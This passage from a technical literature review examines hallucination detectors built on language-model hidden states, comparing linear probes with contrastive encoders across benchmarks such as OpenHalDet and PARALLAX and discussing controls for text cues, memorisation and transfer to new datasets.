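Non-linear detectors sometimes beat linear probes, as in work by Liang and Wang (2025) on flagging individual tokens in free-form text. Lee and colleagues, who cite this work, attribute the result to the difference in task.

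The direction also changes between datasets. The cosine similarity between directions from different datasets averaged only 0.12, compared with 0.85 between directions from two halves of TruthfulQA that covered different categories of question. Lee and colleagues conclude that different types of hallucination have different directions. But the halves of TruthfulQA also share a format and writing style, so quirks of each dataset could produce the same pattern. A probe on Mistral-7B averaged 0.70 on a new dataset even after adapting to it with 500 labelled answers, compared with 0.93 within a dataset.

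### A test with more than two kinds of error

A linear boundary may be enough to separate true answers from false ones, but a non-linear network might help more if the task were to recognise different kinds of error. Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026) tested this in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, using mistakes that students make in mathematics. In one example, the problem is to solve $2n+3\le 3n-7$, and the wrong answer $2\le n$ is labelled as a case where the student used the same operation instead of the inverse.

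Kavuri and colleagues trained probes to recognise 23 such misconceptions from the hidden states of six frozen models. Linear probes were right 41% to 47% of the time, compared with 9.6% for always choosing the most common misconception. A two-layer network did no better than the linear probe in 11 of 12 comparisons, and in the other it gained at most 0.012 in macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common categories equal weight.

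The task had only 565 examples, which may have been too few for a larger network to learn from. On a second dataset, with 15,384 examples and 25 mathematical concepts as labels, the two-layer network scored higher in all 12 comparisons. The average gain was 0.022, on linear scores mostly between 0.73 and 0.80. A non-linear encoder may therefore need a lot of data for even a small improvement.

The study concerns students' errors, which the models only read. Probes given only the question did almost as well, at 40% to 45%, so most of what the probes detected was a property of the question. It was much harder to detect whether an option was correct. Accuracy was 74% to 79%, and calling every option wrong would have scored 75%.

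### Rankings in OpenHalDet

OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, offers a broader comparison of 16 detectors on models' own answers. Its 17 datasets include ordinary questions, summaries, computer code and calls to software tools. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, labels the answers by comparing them with references. Every detector gets the same answers and the same split between training and test data.

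The table gives the AUROC on question answering for seven of the detectors, averaged over eight datasets. Perplexity measures how improbable an answer's words are under the model that generated them, and self-evaluation prompts the model with the question of whether its answer is correct.

| Detector | Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Network, cross-entropy | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
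| MIND | Network, cross-entropy | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| PRISM | Network, cross-entropy | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| SEP | Logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Self-evaluation | None | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Perplexity | None | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| CCS | Linear probe without truth labels | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Over all 17 datasets, SAPLMA has the highest average on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and MIND has the highest on the other two models. Both are small networks that take hidden states as input and are trained with cross-entropy. Three years after its publication, SAPLMA is still among the best detectors. PRISM is a similar network, but its hidden states come from a prompt designed to bring out truthfulness.

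OpenHalDet can't show whether linear probes are worse than non-linear ones, because no two of its detectors differ only in that respect. SEP, a logistic regression trained on the truth labels, falls well behind the best networks on three of the four models, which seems to contradict Lee and colleagues' results. But SEP's inputs also differ, since it joins two hidden states from each answer. This doubles the number of weights, and OpenHalDet describes no tuning of the penalty. Lee and colleagues raised SEP's average AUROC from 0.889 to 0.921 on their data by strengthening the penalty alone.

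Using hidden states doesn't guarantee good results. On Llama-3.2-3B, detectors that use them average 0.659 over all datasets, compared with 0.665 for those that use only the model's probabilities. The hidden-state average includes weak methods such as CCS.

The best scores on question answering, around 0.8, are far below the 0.95 that Lee and colleagues report for supplied answers. The models and datasets differ, but the gap is a reason to doubt that results on supplied answers will carry over to deployed models.

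OpenHalDet doesn't include TSV or any encoder trained on labelled contrastive pairs. CCS doesn't train distances, so its low scores aren't evidence about such encoders. The rankings do set a standard for future encoders, which is to beat SAPLMA and MIND on the same answers.

### Contrastive loss against cross-entropy

None of these studies compares a purely contrastive loss with cross-entropy on the same encoder and data. Beigi and colleagues came closest with InternalInspector, but they added the contrastive term to cross-entropy, and their network trained with cross-entropy alone did unusually badly. Li and Zhu's comparison is cleaner, but the ranking loss in HSRM doesn't train distances.

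Lee and colleagues report training their version of CLAP with a supervised contrastive loss and a classifier, while Suresh and colleagues report training CLAP with binary cross-entropy. Their results can't be used to compare the two losses because the studies used different models and datasets, and neither reports results for both losses. A proper test would also have to tune the penalty separately for each loss and include a linear probe, since a stronger penalty alone improved Lee and colleagues' linear probe by 0.022.

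## Controls for cues in the text and for what the encoder learns by itself

An encoder that beats a linear probe on new answers may still be separating them by something other than truth. The wording of the answers can reveal the label, for example if false answers tend to be longer, and the hidden states will contain that cue. An encoder can also be flexible enough to separate its training examples under any labels. Both kinds of separation are possible even if the hidden states don't represent which answers are true.

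### How wording comes to predict the label

The true and false answers supplied with a benchmark often have different writers. For HaluEval, the benchmark of paired correct and false answers, ChatGPT was instructed to write the false ones. *HaluEval* (2023) also describes a filter that kept the harder examples. A detector can do well on such pairs by recognising text that ChatGPT wrote to mislead.

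When the true and false answers are all a model's own, the labelling rule can still introduce a cue. Many studies use ROUGE-L, which compares an answer with a reference by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines a common rule that labels an answer false if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.3. Suppose the reference is "Hartford" and the model answers "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford". One of its six words matches, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1, and the score is 2/7, or about 0.29. The rule labels this correct answer false but would accept "Hartford" alone, so its labels partly measure length.

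The effect on reported results can be large. On Mistral's answers to questions from Google searches, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with labels from a language-model judge, which agreed much better with human annotators. *The Illusion of Progress* also reports that simple statistics of answer length matched or beat semantic entropy, an established detector that compares the meanings of several sampled answers. Most of the detectors in that study don't train on labels, but an encoder that does could learn length directly.

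*HalluCXR* (2026) found that, in models that describe chest X-rays, response length alone predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's confidence and the type of question raised this only to 0.858.

One way to control for length is to compare answers only with others of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides answers into four equal groups by length and reports an AUROC between 0.955 and 0.980 in each, so length can't explain most of the detector's performance. Length could still help a little in the group with the longest answers, which range from 174 to 854 characters.

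### PARALLAX and the word-overlap score

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu looked for text cues in a much larger comparison, with 22 detection methods, 12 open models and six datasets. They ran all 22 methods on Llama-3.3-70B but only four on the other models. They report that four of the datasets put both a correct and a false answer in the prompt. The other two, HaluBench and RAGTruth, contain answers that models wrote freely. RAGTruth's answers are based on source texts, and human annotators marked the unsupported parts.

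Their control is a word-overlap score. It turns each answer into a list of word counts, gives less weight to words that are common across the dataset (a method called TF-IDF), and takes the cosine between the two lists:

$$s=\cos\big(\text{tfidf}(r_{\text{false}}),\ \text{tfidf}(r_{\text{reference}})\big)$$

The score does not use the language model, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. DRIFT, which *PARALLAX* introduces, is a logistic regression on the differences between average hidden states at four upper layers. The activation-variance method measures how much the hidden states vary over ten sampled answers and trains a classifier on the result.

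| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| MIND, without truth labels | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

When Hussain and Kantarcioglu replaced HaluEval's supplied answers with ones the model wrote itself, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. They conclude that cues in the datasets explain much of the field's apparent progress. On HaluBench, they call only SAPLMA and DRIFT reliable and the methods without truth labels near chance. They report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth.

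Their tables don't fully support this summary. On RAGTruth, activation variance scored 0.78 and PRISM scored 0.39. Most of the label-free methods scored between 0.50 and 0.68 on HaluBench. If the test set contained 100 answers, as the stated split implies, an AUROC would rarely fall more than 0.11 from 0.5 by chance, so 0.67 is weak but probably not due to chance. DRIFT's result on a medical dataset is 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another.

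The low scores on RAGTruth are probably due more to this experiment than to the dataset. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 of its answers, about 400 of them for training. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on RAGTruth for linear probes that use hidden states from a model other than the one that wrote the answers. Those probes were trained on RAGTruth's own training split.

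### What the score uses that a detector would not have

The word-overlap score requires the correct answer, which a detector in use doesn't have. Anyone who had it could compare the two answers directly. "Tokyo" and "Paris" share no words, but this doesn't make "Tokyo" look false on its own. The 0.98 therefore shows that HaluEval's true and false answers differ in wording, but not that a detector could tell from the wording which are false.

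The formula also gives one number for each pair of answers, so it's unclear how a correct answer gets its own score. If the correct answer is compared with itself, its score is always 1, and the AUROC is perfect whenever the false answer uses different words. The AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.69, so the actual calculation must have been different.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu flag a result as an artifact if it is within 0.05 of the word-overlap score, but two methods can have the same AUROC for different reasons. A method can also beat word overlap by a wide margin and still rely on features of the text, such as length or cautious phrasing, that word overlap with a reference captures poorly. Their shuffling test does not rule this out. They shuffled the test labels 30 times and checked that the average AUROC was about 0.5, but any fixed ranking of answers would pass, including a ranking by length.

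*PARALLAX* has no direct results for contrastive encoders, because none of the 22 methods trains an encoder with a contrastive distance loss. The closest are a classifier trained on the difference between an answer and a deliberately corrupted version of it, and a score based on the mean-difference direction. However, an encoder trained on the same hidden states and labels could use the same cues.

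A fairer control would train a text classifier on exactly the text given to the language model. *Structured but Silent* (2026) includes such a control for a different label, the kind of capability a question requires. On 220 questions with deliberately misleading wording, classifiers based on word counts, short phrases or sentence vectors were correct about 62% of the time, compared with 79% for probes on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. The probes evidently used information that these text classifiers did not.

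### Sentence encoders and similarity of use

*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) provides a fairer check of HaluEval, although the study had another purpose. Marín used a standard sentence encoder to measure the cosine similarity between each answer and its question, without a reference answer. This alone gave an AUROC of 0.941 on HaluEval's question-answering data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu are therefore right that HaluEval's text reveals the label, even though their own control can't establish it. SAPLMA's 0.54 on the same dataset is hard to explain, because a probe should learn such a strong cue. SAPLMA may have failed because of the way *PARALLAX* combined both answers in one prompt.

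Marín mainly argues that contrastive encoders for ordinary text group sentences by how people use them, not by truth. "Sydney" and "Canberra" fit the question "What is the capital of Australia?" equally well, so they lie in nearly the same direction from it. Marín predicts that angles can reveal an answer that drifts off topic, but not a wrong fact in an otherwise suitable answer. Marín bases this hypothesis on the training objective, and nobody has proved it for every contrastive encoder.

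To test detection on errors that are less artificial, Marín collected 212 pairs of answers in nine fields, including programming, finance and medicine. One person without expertise wrote each false answer from memory, and the two answers in each pair were similar in length. The score is the share of pairs in which the encoder places the true answer closer to the question than the false one, so guessing gives 50%. The ranges cover four sentence encoders.

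| False answers | True answer closer to the question |
|---|---|
| Written by a person, 212 questions | 69–78% |
| Written by a language model, same questions | 73–76% |
| HaluEval, 500 pairs | 88–97% |

The high scores on HaluEval are more likely to come from something specific to that dataset, such as a difference in length or form, than from the instruction to write something false. Marín attributes them to traces left by that instruction, but a language model was also instructed to write false answers to the 212 questions, and these were no easier to detect than the human-written ones. The cosine similarity between HaluEval's true and false answers was as low as 0.10 with one encoder, compared with 0.72 or more for the human-written pairs.

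Detection also varied with the kind of error. It was 57% in fields where answers follow a fixed template, such as code, and 88% in fields where answers explain how something works. Wrong explanations often contain words from a neighbouring subject. For example, the writer described a gene-editing tool as a way of correcting how proteins fold. Because there was only one writer, some of these patterns may be personal habits.

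On TruthfulQA, the false answers were closer to the questions than the true ones, with an AUROC of 0.365, but a logistic regression trained on the sentence vectors reached 0.731, about the same as SAPLMA and DRIFT in *PARALLAX*. Marín attributes this to writing style, since TruthfulQA's true answers are longer and more cautious. This explanation is plausible, but Marín didn't test it by matching the answers for style. Style of this kind also can't easily account for the much higher scores of Lee and colleagues' linear probes, which reached 0.979 on TruthfulQA with the largest model, though a stronger text classifier might close part of that gap.

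### Contrastive encoders that read only text

Marín used off-the-shelf encoders. Three other studies trained text encoders on truth labels, without any hidden states from the model that wrote the answers.

In *Leveraging Graph Structures to Detect Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2024), Nonkes, Agaronian and colleagues started with 2,000 biomedical questions. For each, they took a correct answer from an existing dataset and had a Llama-2 model write two true and eight misleading statements. BERT turned each statement into a vector of 768 numbers, and a small network trained with the supervised contrastive loss mapped these to new vectors. Finally, the researchers linked statements with similar BERT vectors in a graph and trained a second network to classify each statement using its neighbours.

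The task has four labels, one for misleading statements and three for true statements from different sources, so much of the task is recognising where a true statement came from. The split between training and test data is also weak. Nonkes and colleagues randomly assigned 70% of the statements to training, so almost every question in the test set also has statements in the training set.

*Light-Weight Hallucination Detection using Contrastive Learning for Conditional Text Generation* (Yamada and Arase, 2025) uses RoBERTa, a text model with 125 million parameters, as the encoder and trains it on RAGTruth, which has six models' outputs for each source text. Each triplet has the source text as the anchor, a faithful output as the positive and a hallucinated output as the negative. A classifier trained at the same time decides whether an output is hallucinated.

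Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Cross Paraphrastic Invariance Learning for Hallucination Detection*, tried to make an encoder ignore wording. They translated each document and claim into French, Spanish or Chinese and back, and treated the resulting paraphrases as positive pairs. Each negative pair contained a supported and an unsupported claim about the same document. After training the encoder on these pairs, they trained a classifier on top of it. The printed loss uses cosine similarity where it needs a distance, which would push paraphrases apart, but this is presumably a misprint.

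All three studies compared their detector with a version that skipped the contrastive training:

| Study | Measure on test data | Without contrastive loss | With contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonkes and colleagues | Average recall over four labels | 48.3% | 51.4% |
| Yamada and Arase, RoBERTa | F1 | 66.8% | 69.5% |
| Yamada and Arase, Phi-3.5 | F1 | 68.5% | 68.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | Average F1 over 11 tasks | 76.8% | 79.1% |

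F1 combines precision, the share of flagged answers that are false, with recall, the share of false answers that get flagged. The gains are small, and two of them are less convincing than they look. With RoBERTa, recall rose from 58% to 83% but precision fell from 78% to 60%, so the triplet loss may mainly have made the detector more likely to flag any answer. Reporting the AUROC would have settled this. In the study by Lin and colleagues, most of the gain came from one summarisation task, which improved by 21 points. The average gain over the other ten tasks was about half a point, although the contrastive version used only about 1% of the labelled examples.

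Yamada and Arase also plotted the cosine distance from each source text to its faithful and hallucinated outputs. The two distributions almost coincided before training and had clearly separate peaks afterwards. The same training raised F1 by only 2.7 points, so the plot is a poor guide to how much detection improved.

In RAGTruth and Lin and colleagues' tasks, an output is false if the source text doesn't support it. A text-only encoder reads both the output and the source, so it isn't exploiting a flaw in the data. Hidden states may be the worse input for this kind of error. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), features computed outside the generating model scored between 0.770 and 0.833, while a linear probe on the best of the model's 32 layers scored 0.527. This result contradicts the high scores in *Grounding Probes*, but the studies differ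 in too many ways to tell why.

### Enough dimensions can separate any labels

In the experiments of Nonkes and colleagues, the contrastive loss raised average recall from 51% to 82% on the training statements but by only 3 points on the test statements. Most of the separation the encoder learned was therefore specific to the statements whose labels it had trained on.

A simple count explains why this can happen even with a linear encoder. Take $n$ hidden states $h_1,\dots,h_n$ with $d$ numbers each, and give each one a label $y_i$ of 1 or −1 by tossing a coin. To separate them with a flat boundary, it is enough to find weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

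$$w\cdot h_i+b=y_i\qquad\text{for every } i$$

These are $n$ linear equations with $d+1$ unknowns. If the points are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on, the equations have a solution whenever $n\le d+1$. In two dimensions, a line can split three points into any two groups, provided the points don't all lie on one line. With four points this can fail, because no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other pair.

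With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe without a penalty can fit any labels for up to 4,097 examples. Lee and colleagues had about 3,300 training answers from TruthfulQA, so such a probe could have fitted them perfectly even if the labels had been random. The fit puts every "true" answer at exactly 1 and every "false" one at exactly −1, so a linear encoder with a single output can turn random labels into two perfect clusters, the arrangement that minimises the supervised contrastive loss.

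Mir trained LSD on 800 examples, and GPT-2's hidden states have 768 numbers. This is 31 examples above the limit of 769, so there are some labellings that a flat boundary can't separate. But they are extremely rare. For $n$ points in general position, the fraction of labellings that a flat boundary can separate is

$$\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

With four points in two dimensions, this gives 7/8, so a flat boundary can separate 14 of the 16 labellings. With 800 points in 768 dimensions, the fraction differs from 1 by less than $10^{-180}$, and it falls to one half only at 1,538 points. LSD's networks aren't limited to a flat boundary, so they can fit labels even more flexibly. DRIFT has 49,164 features and about 400 training examples from each of the smaller datasets, far fewer examples than it would take for the fraction to fall to one half.

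A detector that could fit random labels may still work well on new answers. Lee and colleagues' linear probes did, especially with a strong penalty on large weights, which are often needed to fit random labels.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this freedom. They trained probes to recognise parts of speech from the internal vectors of ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

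| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe at the real task but over 20 points better at memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer made it more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, didn't reliably help. By this standard, a contrastive encoder with hundreds of thousands of weights needs a control task more than a linear probe does.

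Random tags work as a control because the same words appear in training and test data, so memorised tags are useful on the test. Applying the method to truth therefore requires random labels that follow something that recurs, such as a topic or a repeated answer. If each answer appeared only once and had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new answers, however much it memorised. With one random label for each topic or repeated answer, a high score would show that the encoder can recognise and memorise topics or answers, and might do the same with the real labels.

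*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions how selectivity is interpreted, because success on a control task depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. Its own probing method scored 74% on random tags, which made it look unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. Hidden states identify words very clearly, so random tags are easier to learn.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes description length as an alternative. This is the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who has only the hidden states, including the bits needed to send the probe. Sending 800 coin tosses takes at least about 800 bits on average, because a probe that memorises them takes as many bits to send as the labels themselves. If a probe predicts labels with 90% accuracy and assigns 90% probability to each prediction, the labels take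 only about 0.47 bits each, plus the bits for the probe. The paper reports that this measure, unlike selectivity, doesn't require tuning the probe's size.

### Shuffled labels

A simpler control is to shuffle the truth labels, retrain the encoder from scratch, and plot or score it in the same way. If the shuffled training data produces equally tight clusters, the clusters in the original plot are not evidence that the encoder learned truth. The retrained encoder should score about 0.5 on new answers. A clearly higher score would point to a leak, such as duplicates that have the same shuffled label in the training and test sets.

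*Refit the Probe* (2026) includes a thorough version of this control, with ten shuffles and three separately trained models for each of several artificial tasks. On one task, deciding whether a count is odd or even, probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while those trained on the real labels scored at least 99.97%. Both sets of probes had the same size and training budget, so memorisation can't explain the difference.

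Shuffling all the labels doesn't control for cues in the text, such as length, because it removes their connection to the labels along with every other connection. If false answers were longer, a probe that detected only length would therefore have high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to mean that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which is too strong a conclusion for truth labels.

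The remedy is to shuffle labels only within groups that share a cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will help when copied into another run. States from earlier positions help more often, so a probe could succeed by recognising position alone. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position preserves that cue and removes any other. Averaged over tasks, the real probes' AUROC was higher than the control probes' by 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B. For truth labels, one could shuffle among answers of similar length on the same topic. The control's AUROC would then measure how well length and topic alone predict the labels.

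### New questions and untrained models

Testing on new questions prevents an encoder from succeeding by remembering questions and their answers. This requires keeping all the answers to a question together, in either the training set or the test set. If the training set contains "Nothing happens" as the true answer about watermelon seeds, the encoder may place a test answer such as "They pass through your body" near it without detecting that it is true. But new questions from the same dataset usually have the same writers and labelling rule, so the encoder can still rely on cues such as length and style.

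An untrained-model baseline keeps the text and removes what the language model has learned. The researcher gives the model random weights, runs the same answers through it, and trains the encoder on the resulting hidden states. Random layers still pass on a lot of information about which words occur and in what order. If the encoder separates true from false answers about as well as it does with the trained model, the language model's knowledge isn't needed to explain the separation.

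Hewitt and Liang show how strong such a baseline can be. They kept ELMo's vectors for individual words but replaced the layers that combine them with untrained ones. A linear probe on this untrained version recognised parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% on ELMo's first and second trained layers. Although the second trained layer improved accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 20.6 for the untrained version, so the probe on the trained layer probably relied less on memorising words.

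Even when a trained model clearly beats an untrained one, the result doesn't show that the trained model represents the facts, because training also improves how it represents style. Statements that differ only in a fact are a better test. On the statements that Azaria and Mitchell made from tables, their classifier worked much better with hidden states from OPT or Llama-2 than with BERT's sentence vectors. This gap may partly reflect how well each model represents text in general, since BERT is a much weaker model, but length and style can hardly explain it.

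## Tests on new datasets, tasks and wordings

An encoder can lower a contrastive loss by using any feature that separates the training pairs, whether or not that feature is truth. If every false answer in a training set is long and every true one is short, an encoder that detects only length can reach the lowest possible loss. It would then do no better than chance on a new dataset where length is unrelated to truth.

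Most tests on new data use probes trained with cross-entropy, but the problem they reveal also applies to contrastive encoders.

### When the type of task predicts the label

RAGTruth, a dataset of human-annotated responses based on source texts, contains three tasks: answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into prose (data-to-text). Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that hallucinations are far more common in the data-to-text task. In the test responses from Llama-2 7B, 82% of data-to-text outputs contained a hallucination, compared with about a third for the other tasks.

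One test used a rule that ignores the response and flags every data-to-text output as hallucinated. With equal numbers of responses from each task, these outputs make up 54% of the hallucinated responses and 12% of the others. The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is 0.5 plus half the difference between these two rates, which gives 0.71 here. SAPLMA scored 0.70, and ReDeEP, a more elaborate detector based on attention and feed-forward blocks, scored 0.73 to 0.75. On each task separately, one version of ReDeEP scored only 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text.

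A linear probe identified the data-to-text task perfectly from one hidden state, probably because that task's prompts contain data in a distinctive format. A contrastive encoder trained on all three tasks could therefore reduce its loss considerably by placing the data-to-text outputs in their own cluster. That cluster would contain more than half of the hallucinated responses, so a plot would seem to show true and false answers partly separated.

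Dubanowska and colleagues then applied detectors trained on RAGTruth to SQuAD, the reading-comprehension dataset. The linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.51, and SAPLMA's from 0.75 to 0.55. The linear probe's result may exaggerate the failure, because its AUROCs nearly match its average recall over the two classes, as they would if they had been calculated from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. In that case, a badly placed cut-off could produce 0.51 even if the probe still ranked answers fairly well. SAPLMA's figures don't show this pattern, and its 0.55 is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

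### Transfer between kinds of question

Orgad and colleagues tested transfer between ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, common-sense reasoning and film reviews. They trained linear probes on a model's answers to one dataset and tested them on its answers to another. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, which might suggest a general truth signal.

A much simpler score explains most of this. It is the lowest of the model's raw output scores for the tokens of the exact answer, such as "Hartford". On trivia questions with Mistral-7b-instruct, this score had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.85 for a probe trained on the same dataset. Probes trained on a different dataset rarely beat the simple score, even though the test favoured them in two ways. Orgad and colleagues chose the best layer and token for each target dataset, and they treated an AUROC below 0.5 as if the probe's ranking had been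 reversed, so 0.4 became 0.6.

The probes transferred best between tasks that require similar skills. Those trained on one set of factual questions worked on other sets, and probes also transferred to some extent among common-sense tasks. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models represent truthfulness in several skill-specific ways.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues trained linear probes on three models' answers to seven datasets in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), using a language model to judge whether the answers were correct. Probes trained on any of three factual question sets also worked on the other two, but the biology and mathematics probes mostly worked only in their own field. The cosine similarity between probes' weights had a correlation of 0.59 with how well the probes transferred.

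Azizian and colleagues take this to show that the directions are nearly orthogonal and that this causes the failures. The evidence for both claims is weaker than the transfer results themselves. Most of the cosines were below 0.5, but two random directions among 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so even 0.3 would be a strong similarity. (*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports cosines no higher than 0.31 between correctness directions from three other datasets.) Two probes can also have orthogonal weights and still rank answers alike. Take weights of (1, 1) and (1, −1), and suppose the two coordinates are independent, with standard deviations of 3 and 1. The cosine between the weights is 0, but the correlation between the probes' scores is

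$$\frac{3^2-1^2}{3^2+1^2}=0.8$$

because both scores depend mostly on the first coordinate.

More varied training data might keep a detector from relying on the quirks of any one dataset. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six of seven datasets and tested them on the remaining one, where they still performed substantially worse than a probe trained on that dataset. Replacing the linear probe with a network of 16 small specialist probes and a layer that chooses between them made no difference. Six datasets may be too few. Liu and colleagues, cited in the study by Poulis and colleagues described below, found that transfer improved with more than 40 datasets.

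The choice of cut-off is another problem. With the default cut-off, probes trained on six datasets accepted 34% of the wrong answers in the seventh on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. The most cautious way of choosing the cut-off reduced the average to 9%, but it also reduced the share of correct answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

There is less evidence about contrastive encoders. Azizian and colleagues report that InternalInspector did significantly worse on data unlike its training data, even though it was trained with a contrastive loss and had access to every layer.

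### From written statements to a model's own answers

Changing who wrote the answers can matter as much as changing the subject. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) reproduced the results of Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA, then made the test harder in two steps.

The first step was to make the false statements more plausible. Azaria and Mitchell's random replacements produced sentences such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Servedio and colleagues chose replacements to which the language model assigned about the same probability as the truth, and left out facts that the model seemed not to have learned. SAPLMA's accuracy with Llama-2 7B fell from 83% to 74% when they trained it on the original statements, and was 77% when they trained it on the new ones, so it evidently didn't depend entirely on absurd falsehoods.

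The researchers then tested SAPLMA on sentences that the language models had written in answer to trivia questions. Each model answered each question ten times, GPT-4o mini judged the answers, and the researchers kept only questions that the model got right about half the time. SAPLMA, trained on the original written statements, was mostly between 45% and 65% accurate, depending on the source of the questions and the layer. On answers to TruthfulQA questions, it was between 46% and 57% accurate.

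SAPLMA averaged only 55% to 60% accuracy even when trained on other trivia answers by the same model, so the move from written statements to a model's own answers is not enough to explain this result. The choice of questions probably explains some of the low accuracy. If a model gets every question right half the time, recognising hard questions doesn't help a detector. Orgad and colleagues' probes were much more accurate on trivia, but they could use question difficulty. They also did best when they read the token that completes the answer, while Servedio and colleagues used the last token of the sentence.

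Lee and colleagues' pilot gives clearer evidence of a failure to transfer, since the direction they derived from supplied answers did no better than guessing on a model's own answers. But the cause of the failure is also uncertain, because supplied and generated answers to TruthfulQA differ in style as well as authorship.

Some predictions depended heavily on wording. A SAPLMA probe trained on Llama-2's trivia answers gave "Roquefort cheese is made from sheep's milk" a score of 0.79 out of 1 for truth. It gave "The milk of sheep is used to make 'Roquefort Cheese'" 0.49 and the false version with cow's milk 0.85.

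### Negation, counting and arithmetic

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi used simpler statements to find out where transfer fails. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), they trained linear probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They supplied all the statements, some about a single fact ("The city of Paris is in France") and others involving negation, counting or arithmetic.

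In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on single facts were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But when Poulis and colleagues applied the probes from layers 4 to 10 to negated statements, the AUROC was close to 0, meaning that the probes almost always ranked false statements above true ones. They may have detected whether the city and the country belong together, which would be right for "Paris is in France" but wrong for "Paris is not in Australia". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both types of statement.

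An encoder trained at one of the early layers could have the same problem. True negated statements would land in the cluster for false ones, and the clusters might be very tight. A held-out set of ordinary statements wouldn't reveal this, because early and middle layers both score almost perfectly on it. Choosing a layer that transfers requires validation data with the kind of variation that the detector will be used on.

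Counting was harder than negation. One task asked whether a statement such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" was true of a list of five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57, while a probe trained on lists of five had 0.82. The hidden states therefore contained information about the correct answer that the transferred probe missed. In arithmetic, probes trained on one-step sums did much worse on two-step sums and worse still on three-step sums. Harder statements were also longer, so length may have contributed to the lower scores.

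Some transfer between very different datasets did succeed. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the single facts, their negations and statements that joined two facts. Shared wording or topic is unlikely to explain this, since equations and sentences about cities have little in common. The result is good evidence that some truth signal extends beyond one dataset, at least for simple statements supplied to the model.

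Poulis and colleagues also put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. Asking a model to judge a statement evidently changes the hidden states that a detector uses. For simple factual statements, the probe directions with and without this wording were almost orthogonal in some layers, and probes trained without the question sometimes worked much worse when tested with it. When both training and testing included the question, transfer from arithmetic to simple facts improved, and the average AUROC for one-step sums rose from 0.96 to 1.0.

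### Typos, word order and translation

When a detector fails on altered text, the hidden states may no longer separate true from false, or they may separate them along a different direction. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues tested for the first possibility in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025). They altered true and false statements and trained new probes on each altered version, so no probe had to transfer from one wording to another.

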